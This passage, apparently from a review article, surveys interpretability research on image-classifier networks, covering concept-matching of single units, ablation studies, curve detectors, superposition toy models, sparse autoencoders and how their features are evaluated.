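| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 9 | 158 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 8 | 151 |

The automatic count shows a similar trend in VGG-16, the network with the aeroplane unit. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the figures were 28, 25, 9 and 8. For these counts, Bau and colleagues marked the top 1% of locations rather than the top 0.5%, and used a second network rather than people to label the pixels. The second network's average overlap score on objects was only 23.4%, so its labelling errors may explain some of the poor matches.

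Among architectures, ResNet matched the most distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Layer size may partly explain this ranking, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. VGG came first when matches were counted as a share of the layer's units. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units also produced many more matches with about the same accuracy, though widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet's single objects, possibly because recognising a kitchen involves recognising several things in it.

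The concepts also depend on what the network is trained to do. A network that had learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. Three AlexNets that started from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors. In AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Some units changed what they detected during training, including two that started out detecting roads and ended up detecting cars and aeroplanes.

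All this supports the view that standard training produces legible units even though it isn't designed to. But the number of legible units depends on routine choices made for other reasons. Removing dropout from AlexNet gave more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer to speed up training, sharply reduced the number of legible units, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

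### What the list of concepts leaves out

Network Dissection can only find concepts that are on its list. A unit that responds to an understandable concept will not be classed as interpretable if nobody has labelled that concept, as Bau and colleagues acknowledged from the start.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used AND, OR and NOT to combine concepts from Network Dissection's list. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another scene classifier. Network Dissection alone labelled unit 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A ten-term formula that included volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields raised the score to 0.17. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single concept on the list.

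Another unit had the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape". The images all contain vertical rails, but the list has no entry for those, so the formula looks like nonsense without the images.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% responded to some meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. Such units are a main reason for the rival account in which concepts occupy shared directions. Using formulas of ten terms instead of single concepts raised the average score only from 0.059 to 0.099. Part of that rise comes from the method, since a search over longer formulas can hardly score lower than one over single concepts, and most of what the units do remains unexplained.

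*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* finds a matching unit for only about a quarter of the listed concepts. A network might represent the rest across several units, or not at all.

The threshold is a separate problem, because the method looks only at the top 0.5% of locations and ignores what a unit does everywhere else. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) criticise such labels as incomplete for this reason. Their method divides a unit's activations into several ranges and looks for a separate formula for each.

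### Single units and random directions

The overlap counts would mean much less if any direction in a layer matched human concepts as well as a single unit does, and Szegedy and colleagues had claimed something close to this in 2013. For a layer with activations φ(x), they searched a set of held-out images for those that maximised ⟨φ(x), v⟩, the activation along a direction v. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit might share a round lower stroke, while those for a random direction might share a loop at the lower left. They found similar results for AlexNet with photographs. Their evidence was rows of such images, which they judged by eye.

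Bau and colleagues used rotation to test whether training lines concepts up with single units. If it does, rotating the axes should reduce the number of concepts that appear. If nearly every direction carries a concept, rotation should change which concepts appear but not how many. In the AlexNet layer they rotated, each new coordinate was a weighted sum of all 256 units, with a typical weight of 1/16, and the number of concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations lowered it by less.

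Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn from the rotated units without first undoing the rotation. They kept the lower layers of a scene classifier fixed and retrained the top three layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with rotated ones, so the later layers don't need input from units that people can interpret.

The rotation test refutes the claim that single units are no more interpretable than other directions, at least when interpretability is measured by overlap with labelled concepts. The difference between scene and object training can't explain the conflict with Szegedy and colleagues, because Zhou and colleagues repeated the rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the number of concept detectors fell there too. The drop was smaller than in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

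A better explanation is that a handful of extreme images can make a direction seem to match a concept more closely than it does. The top images for one rotated direction all showed heads, yet its overlap with heads across the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit. Szegedy and colleagues were probably right about what they saw, but top images were too weak a test for their conclusion.

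The rotation test has a major limitation, because it compares units only with random directions. If a layer represents "dog" by a particular combination of three units, a random rotation would almost certainly miss that combination, and so would an inspection of single units. The result therefore shows that units are better than random directions, but not that they are the best directions available.

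It also doesn't explain why training favours the units' axes. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation helps a network rotate its axes during training, which would account for the lower count in AlexNet. But this effect can't be decisive, because ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalisation throughout and still matched the most concepts.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The circuits research on InceptionV1 tried to work out how the network computes a small number of its units and how later layers use them. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that many units represent understandable features, and that the weights connecting them form understandable algorithms, which they called circuits.

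Their best example is a family of curve detectors in the early layers, each of which responds to curved lines at a particular orientation. The case for them combines several kinds of evidence:

- Images optimised to activate the units show curves.
- The photographs that activate them strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that activate them moderately tend to contain less perfect ones.
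- The units respond to artificially drawn curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When a researcher gradually rotates a curve, one detector falls silent as the detector for the next orientation becomes active.
- The weights feeding into a curve detector look like a method for detecting curves, assembled from simpler line detectors.
- Later units that use the curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
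- Setting the weights by hand, according to this understanding, produces a working curve detector.

This is much stronger evidence than a list of top images, because each kind of evidence has different weaknesses. In photographs, a feature often appears with its usual surroundings, so the unit may be responding to those instead. Drawing curves on varied backgrounds removes this ambiguity. An optimised image may show a cause that operates only in synthetic pictures, and the photographs help rule that out.

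The same researchers also traced a unit for cars in a later layer, which draws on units for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. But nobody has studied a whole network this carefully, and curves are unusually easy to test because a researcher can draw them at any angle. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to find directions shared among many units, to identify curve detectors that the study of single units missed.

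### Does accuracy depend on legible units?

A unit could respond to beds and still make no difference to the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave reasons to worry about this. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

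Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then *ablated* units one at a time, fixing each unit's activation at zero, and recorded how much the network's loss on test images increased.

Morcos and colleagues removed units from trained networks to test whether the networks relied most on selective ones, and found that they did not. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so selective units mattered less than others, though nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than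 the rest. Morcos and colleagues concluded that research built on highly selective units might be misleading.

They also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their learning rate, starting weights and order of images. The five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. Networks that do better on new images therefore seem to rely less on individual units.

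Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed with the measurements but objected to averaging accuracy over all classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

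For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes and only 200 test images in each, the largest drop will look big by chance alone, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions as a control. Removing these directions caused smaller worst-class drops, which is good evidence that single units specialise. A unit's selectivity was a fairly good guide to the drop in the worst-affected class, though a poor guide to the drop in overall accuracy.

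Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG-16 when they removed groups of units. They tested the network on telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing is right half the time. The four units that mattered most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer (512 in all) | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
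| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

They ranked the units on training images and used separate images to measure the loss of accuracy from removing them, so selection bias doesn't explain the result. Removing the 20 most important units for each of the 365 classes reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

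These results counter the claim that networks make no use of selective units. Class selectivity is also a flawed measure of how easy a unit is to understand. A wheel detector is easy to understand, but it should be active on buses, bicycles and tractors, so its selectivity for any one class is low. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the best concept matches tended to be important to many classes. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured selectivity for features.

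If several units do the same job, ablating one changes little, and the job looks unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites an experiment in which ablating many units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial after all. Ablation also can only test a network that already relies on its units, so it can't show whether training had to produce selective units.

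Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tackled that last question by adding average selectivity to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. Both are forms of explicit regularisation, while α = 0 gives ordinary training. Twenty copies of each network were trained at each value of α.

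Discouraging selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, cutting mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, and accuracy fell below its original level only when selectivity dropped below 0.12. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest α tried, and at α = 5 the ResNet18's accuracy had dropped to about 25%.

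A network might move its selectivity out of single units and into combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the linear combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had lost selectivity rather than only moving it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Network Dissection finds most of its object detectors in those late layers, so the information there may well have survived in combinations of units.

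Selective units are therefore not necessary for good accuracy, but a network that has them may still use them. The network with the ski-resort units came out of standard training, and it fails to recognise ski resorts without those units. The selectivity experiments do undermine the hope that legible units are the natural way to solve the task and that any good network would learn them.

### Predicting errors from what units detect

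If a description of a unit is right and the network uses the unit as the description implies, a researcher should be able to predict mistakes the network will make.

Zhou and colleagues automated a version of this test. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting weights and recorded which class lost the most accuracy when they removed each unit. On three of the copies, they fitted a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's overlap scores with labelled concepts. It predicted the right class, out of 365, for 38.7% of units in the other two copies. This is far better than guessing, but the prediction was still wrong for most units. Predictions from selectivity and from correlation with the class scores were about as accurate, at 38.1% and 38.3%.

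Other predictions concern how a network will classify images. In 2019 Shan Carter and colleagues published *Activation Atlas*, which maps the combinations of activations that occur in InceptionV1 and shows a picture for each. One of the pictures for activations that favoured the class "great white shark" resembled the stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. That mistake would be hard to guess without looking inside the network. However, the pictures represented patterns across many units, so the result is stronger evidence that features can be interpreted than that single units carry them.

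Mu and Andreas made similar predictions from single units. In the layer they studied, each unit has a weight for each class, which determines whether the unit's activity raises or lowers that class's score. Their formulas describe what activates the unit. One unit, for example, responds to water or rivers that are not blue, so pasting muddy water into a photograph should raise the scores of the classes that the unit favours. Mu and Andreas report that such "copy-paste" images change the network's behaviour in predictable ways, though they call the examples crude. A pasted patch will also activate many other units, so a successful prediction confirms that the description captured something the network uses, but does not show that this unit alone was responsible.

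They also found that the network was more accurate on images where its better-explained units were active (a correlation of 0.31). In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, however, the correlation was −0.60, because the units that were easiest to describe had learned crude shortcuts based on particular words.

A label such as "bed detector" that holds for ordinary photographs can fail for adversarially altered versions that look the same to a person. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while those for beds, heads and sofas became active where the photograph showed no such things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that mattered most to the original class and the new one. This is partly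 to be expected, since an attack can hardly change the classification without changing the units that determine it.

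## The view that concepts are packed into shared directions

One unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Zoom In* that the unit is not detecting something these have in common. The images they synthesised for the unit showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature.

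Polysemantic units make it hard to trace how a network computes anything. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 connections.

On this view, the unit that responds to both cats and cars is normal, whereas it would be a defect if each concept belonged to a single unit. The network may have one feature for cats and another for cars, each a different combination of many units, with this unit included in both.

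### More features than units

This account starts from the idea that a layer's activations are a sum of features, each pointing in its own direction:

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots + x_n W_n$$

Here h is the vector of activations, x_i is the strength of feature i in the image, and W_i is that feature's direction, a list with one number for each unit. If the number for a unit is large in both the cat direction and the car direction, the unit will respond to both cats and cars. The features can be complicated, non-linear functions of the pixels, because only the last step, from features to activations, has to be a sum.

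A later layer can read a feature's strength by projecting h onto its direction. If all the directions have length 1, the result is

$$W_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \,(W_i \cdot W_j)$$

The second term is interference, which is the false signal from other features whose directions overlap with W_i. It disappears if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with 512 units has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. If the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fits grows exponentially with the number of units. *Superposition* means using this extra room to represent more features than there are units.

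Whether the interference is tolerable depends on how many features are active at once. Two random directions in a 512-unit layer typically have an overlap of about 1/√512, or 0.044. If five other features are active at strength 1, their false signals partly cancel and typically add up to about √5 × 0.044, or 0.10, which is small next to a true signal of 1. If 500 are active, they add up to about 0.99, which is nearly as large as the true signal and makes it impossible to read reliably. A layer can therefore hold many more features than units as long as most of the features are absent from any given image. This is plausible for photographs, since most positions in an image contain no dog's head or curve.

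Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed this hypothesis in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They also suggested why features line up with single units at all, which the rotation test on AlexNet left unexplained. The non-linear function in a convolutional layer acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from other directions and may encourage features to align with them. Superposition works against this alignment, because features can't all have their own axis if there are more features than axes. On this view, we should expect a layer to have some clean units and some polysemantic ones.

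### The toy model

In an image classifier, nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Elhage and colleagues therefore made up their own data, in which the features were known in advance. Each input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m hidden units, where m is smaller than n, and then recover them:

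$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance I_i of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, a network with m hidden units always represents the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues give an example with five features and two hidden units. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposed directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

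Two features can share one hidden unit if their weights have opposite signs. With weights of +1 and −1, the unit's value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the network recovers both features correctly. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 0.6, then h is −0.6 and both are again correct, because the ReLU sets the negative estimate of x₁ to 0. The scheme fails only when both features are active. For example, if x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.6, then h is 0.2 and the network returns 0.2 and 0.

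The alternative is to store x₁ perfectly and always guess the average value for x₂. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features matter equally. The average squared errors are

$$\text{opposed pair: } \frac{p^2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{one feature dropped: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

When both features are always active, the opposed pair has four times the error (0.33 against 0.083). When each is active 10% of the time, it has about a ninth of the error (0.0033 against 0.031). The two strategies have equal error when each feature is active with probability p = 4/7. The best solution therefore changes abruptly as sparsity rises past that point. Elhage and colleagues also saw such jumps in trained networks and compare them to phase changes in physics.

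Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false signal of 0.31 on each neighbour. The ReLU doesn't remove positive signals, so the network also needs an offset of −0.31 to cancel the false ones. The offset reduces the true signal to 0.69, but the network can compensate with larger weights.

Later work gives some of this stronger support. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows that, for two models of sparse data, a suitable offset makes the output non-zero for exactly the active features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature equal importance and describes a regime in which the hidden layer represents more features than it has units but leaves others out completely. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses the same model to argue that interference makes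 networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

The toy model proves that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but it is much weaker evidence about image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues chose the number of features and how rarely they occurred, and trained the network only to reconstruct them. A classifier can discard anything that doesn't help predict the label, so it may have fewer features to store. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that shapes like the pentagon are partly specific to their set-up.

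### Recovering the directions with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer does hold features in superposition, finding them means working backwards from the activations h to a set of directions and strengths, without knowing either. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that attempts this. Researchers train it on activations collected from the vision network, whose own weights stay fixed. An encoder turns each activation vector into a longer list of strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

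$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The offsets b and c are learned, and σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU. Each entry of z is called a latent, and each latent has its own direction, which is a column of W_dec. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength used:

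$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

Some versions drop the penalty and instead keep only the K largest latents, setting all others to zero.

Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder's dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If an image produces the activations (3, 4), the autoencoder could rebuild them exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second, which uses a single latent.

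The version that keeps the K largest latents gets the same answer if K is 1, the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same three directions. Projecting the activations (3, 4) onto them gives 3, 4 and 5. The encoder keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Projecting (4, 1) gives 4, 1 and 3.2. The encoder keeps the 4, the decoder returns (4, 0), and the squared error is 1.

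If the third direction stands for fur, both units respond to fur as well as to other things, and someone studying either unit alone would find it polysemantic. However, the two exact solutions fitted the data equally well, and the autoencoder selected one because it was shorter. Its objective does not measure whether a person would recognise the result.

### The curve detectors that units did not show

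The curve detectors of InceptionV1 make a good test because researchers had already studied them closely and knew which ones were missing. The known units cover many orientations, but none respond to curves at certain angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network, with between two and eight times as many latents as units. Gorton then used artificially drawn curves at a range of angles to find which orientations each latent responded to. Some latents closely matched the known units, while others responded to curves at angles where no unit did.

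Gorton also looked at a "double curve" unit, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. Earlier researchers had suspected that it was polysemantic. The autoencoder mostly split it into three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this third latent was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent weakened and the two single-curve latents grew stronger.

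Less tidy units could also be broken down into separate features. One early unit that the circuits researchers had been unable to classify contributed to latents for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. Another, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

To avoid a problem in earlier work, Gorton sampled images from ten levels of activation instead of looking only at those that activated a latent most. The drawn curves also support the main result better than photographs could. Still, the paper presents examples, and Gorton says it doesn't try to show systematically how typical they are. The tests also examine what activates the latents, not whether later layers use them.

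InceptionV1 divides many of its layers into parallel branches with different filter sizes. As a shortcut, Gorton trained the autoencoders for two of the layers on a single branch, expecting each feature to stay within one. Later experiments on a whole layer showed that many features were spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch Gorton had used. The original autoencoders must therefore have missed other features, but this doesn't invalidate the curve detectors, which were among the most concentrated. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of features that span layers, and concludes that understanding the whole network needs more work.

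### Units against learned directions

A few well-chosen latents can't show whether learned directions are generally easier to understand than units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this with 481 people in three online experiments, two on ResNet50 and one on VGG16.

They didn't use sparse autoencoders. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, collects the activations of many images in a matrix A, with one row per image, and looks for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

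$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0, \quad D \ge 0$$

The columns of D are the directions, and Z holds the strength of each direction in each image. The activations in these layers are never negative, so Colin and colleagues did not want directions with negative entries, which a sparse autoencoder can produce. They also considered the factorisation more stable than a sparse autoencoder.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a learned direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images between them. The participant had to pick the new image that shared a visual pattern with the strongly activating ones. Each participant worked only with units or only with learned directions, and did 40 trials after a practice session. The 80 ResNet50 units came from 43 layers, and the 80 VGG16 units came from 11.

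People did consistently better with learned directions than with individual units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This addresses the main limitation of the rotation test, which compared units only with random directions. Meaningful combinations of units seem to exist, and people seem to find them clearer than individual units.

Colin and colleagues also measured how far each learned direction d was spread over the p units of its layer, using a score that runs from 0 to 1:

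$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d\rVert_1 / \lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

In the numerator's fraction, the top norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values and the bottom norm is the vector's length. In a layer with four units, a direction that uses only one unit scores 1, one that uses two equally scores 0.59, and one that uses all four equally scores 0. Directions in ResNet50 were more spread out across units than those in VGG16, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign of greater superposition. ResNet50 was also more interpretable than VGG16, but this only became apparent when people were tested on learned directions. Rankings of networks based on single units, such as Network Dissection's, may therefore partly measure how well features line up with units.

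The nine images came from the 150 that most activated a unit, so the task tests whether the images that produce the strongest responses look alike and gives little evidence about those that produce weaker ones. The claim by Szegedy and colleagues about random directions had the same weakness. The result also may not extend to sparse autoencoders, because the directions tested came from matrix factorisation. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) have since tested people on sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*.

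### Are the recovered directions concepts?

Activations could be sparse sums of a large number of directions even if people can't understand those directions. Elhage and colleagues deliberately avoided defining a feature as something a person understands. Their working definition is a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and they point out that people might not understand some of these properties.

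Researchers often judge a vision autoencoder by measures that test only the first claim, such as reconstruction error. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked whether such measures are also evidence about the second. They trained 27 sparse autoencoders, one for each combination of three autoencoder designs, three vision transformers and three image collections, and compared the usual measures with an autointerpretability score.

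This score measures how well a description of a latent predicts its activations. The procedure divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model describes every square. A language model infers a concept from the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the latent. A language model then predicts the latent's activation in each square of ten new images, half of them strongly activating and half random, using only the concept and the captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

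The autoencoders reconstructed the activations well in every case, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variance. The average autointerpretability score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The table gives results for one transformer, DINOv2, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Design | Density of the code | Variance explained | Coherence | Monosemanticity score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
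| Standard (penalty) | 0.501 | 0.925 | 0.315 | 0.0059 | 0.280 |
| K largest latents | 0.200 | 0.918 | 0.951 | 0.0026 | 0.082 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.008 | 0.979 | 0.953 | 0.0010 | 0.433 |

Density is high when many latents are active at once. Coherence measures the overlap between directions, so a value near zero means they are almost perpendicular. The monosemanticity score is high when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. Matching pursuit, a design that selects directions one at a time, has the best autointerpretability score in the table and the worst monosemanticity score, although both scores are supposed to measure interpretability.

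Across the 27 autoencoders, neither of these two scores correlated strongly with the other or with any other measure. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign from what the superposition account predicts. For example, under that account, sparse codes should occur together with nearly perpendicular directions, but sparser codes came with more overlap between directions.

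That last finding deserves some caution because the designs have very different densities, so the correlation mostly compares three designs rather than 27 independent cases. The standard autoencoders are also a poor test of a theory about sparsity, since about half the entries in their codes were nonzero.

The autointerpretability score is also imperfect, because captions lose visual detail. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could result from errors by the captioner or the language model. The score does depend on the captions, since shuffling them at random reduced it from 0.35 to about zero in one set-up. To check it against human judgement, they ran a small survey on two latents, which responded to branches and water. Over 14 images, people's scores and the language model's had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. The study is therefore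 good evidence that the usual measures aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence that the latents are hard for people to understand.

### Checking latents against labelled concepts

Another way to test the second claim is to compare latents with concepts that people have marked in images, much as Network Dissection did for units. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) did this for CLIP and DINOv2, using bird photographs labelled with attributes such as a striped belly and everyday scenes labelled with their objects.

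They treated each latent as either on or off for a given image and looked for the latents that best matched each label. They scored matches by F₁, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images activating the latent that have the label) and recall (the share of images with the label that activate the latent). Because an autoencoder may split one concept between several latents, they also allowed up to three latents to match a label together, which consistently gave better matches than single latents.

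A good match may still come from things that occur together, like the cow and the grass. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one labelled property, for instance a bird whose breast had changed from plain to spotted. The latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

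Each Δ is the average change in whether at least one matched latent is on. Latents that always responded correctly to such a swap would score 2, and latents that did not respond to it would score 0.

Klotz and colleagues then applied these measures and several established ones to an autoencoder with random, untrained weights, and to purely random activations. A measure of interpretability should drop sharply in both cases. The matching score did, and the score for edited images fell almost to zero. The monosemanticity score hardly changed. Another established measure, based on whether images that were close together in the original representation stay close in the new one, gave the untrained autoencoder a better score than the trained ones.

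Chiaburu and colleagues used the same monosemanticity score. If the score barely distinguishes a trained autoencoder from random numbers, the disagreement they found between it and other measures may be due more to a bad measure than to a deep puzzle about interpretability.

The trained autoencoders outperformed the random baselines, so their latents carry some information about human concepts. As an upper limit, Klotz and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier for each label directly on the vision model's representation. On the bird attributes, every type of autoencoder scored well below this limit. The representation contained directions that separated the labelled concepts quite well, but the autoencoders, trained without labels, mostly failed to isolate them. These results support the idea that human concepts correspond to directions, but not the hope that looking for sparse directions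 will find them.

Larger dictionaries didn't reliably help. They produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. After this correction, the autoencoder that keeps the K largest latents matched the bird attributes better as its dictionary grew to 2,048 directions, but its score on the edited images peaked early and fell steeply. On everyday scenes, three of the four designs also responded less well to the edits once the dictionary became large. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

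Like Network Dissection, their method counts only labelled patterns. Poor labels also make the test with edited images less reliable.

### Different runs, different directions

If an autoencoder finds features that are really in the network, it should find the same ones when retrained from different random weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that it often does not. Individual latents may differ between runs, while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

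This is the same ambiguity that arose when a rotation mixed the units for stripes and wheels. Requiring sparsity reduces it, because some axes give sparser activity than others, but apparently does not single out one set of axes. Hu and colleagues conclude that the features found by sparse autoencoders are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity.

Some of the instability may arise because certain concepts don't correspond to single directions. Chiaburu and colleagues point to work arguing that concepts can fill subspaces of various sizes or lie along curved surfaces. The orientation of a curve could be one such concept, since it varies continuously around a circle. An autoencoder has to divide the circle into separate detectors, and the number and position of the divisions may depend on the size of the dictionary and the sparsity penalty. If so, there may be no fixed number of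 curve detectors to find, although Gorton's new detectors show that InceptionV1 represents curves at angles that no single unit covers.

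## The view that networks rely on patterns people cannot see

The least hopeful account rejects an assumption that the previous two share, that people could understand a network's features if they looked in the right place, whether at single units or at directions. Standard training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and some of those patterns may be invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

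If this view is right, better visualisation methods won't help and could even mislead, because image priors suppress noisy patterns, some of which the network may be using. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. To get both, researchers would have to change how they train it.

### Useful features and robustly useful features

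Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" more broadly than usual. For them it is any function f that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network computes it. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

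It is *robustly useful* if it still tends to agree after the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\,\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its agreement with the label becomes negative under attack. Standard training does not discourage networks from using such features, whereas adversarial training does, because its perturbations make the features indicate a wrong label.

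### Ten thousand weak inputs

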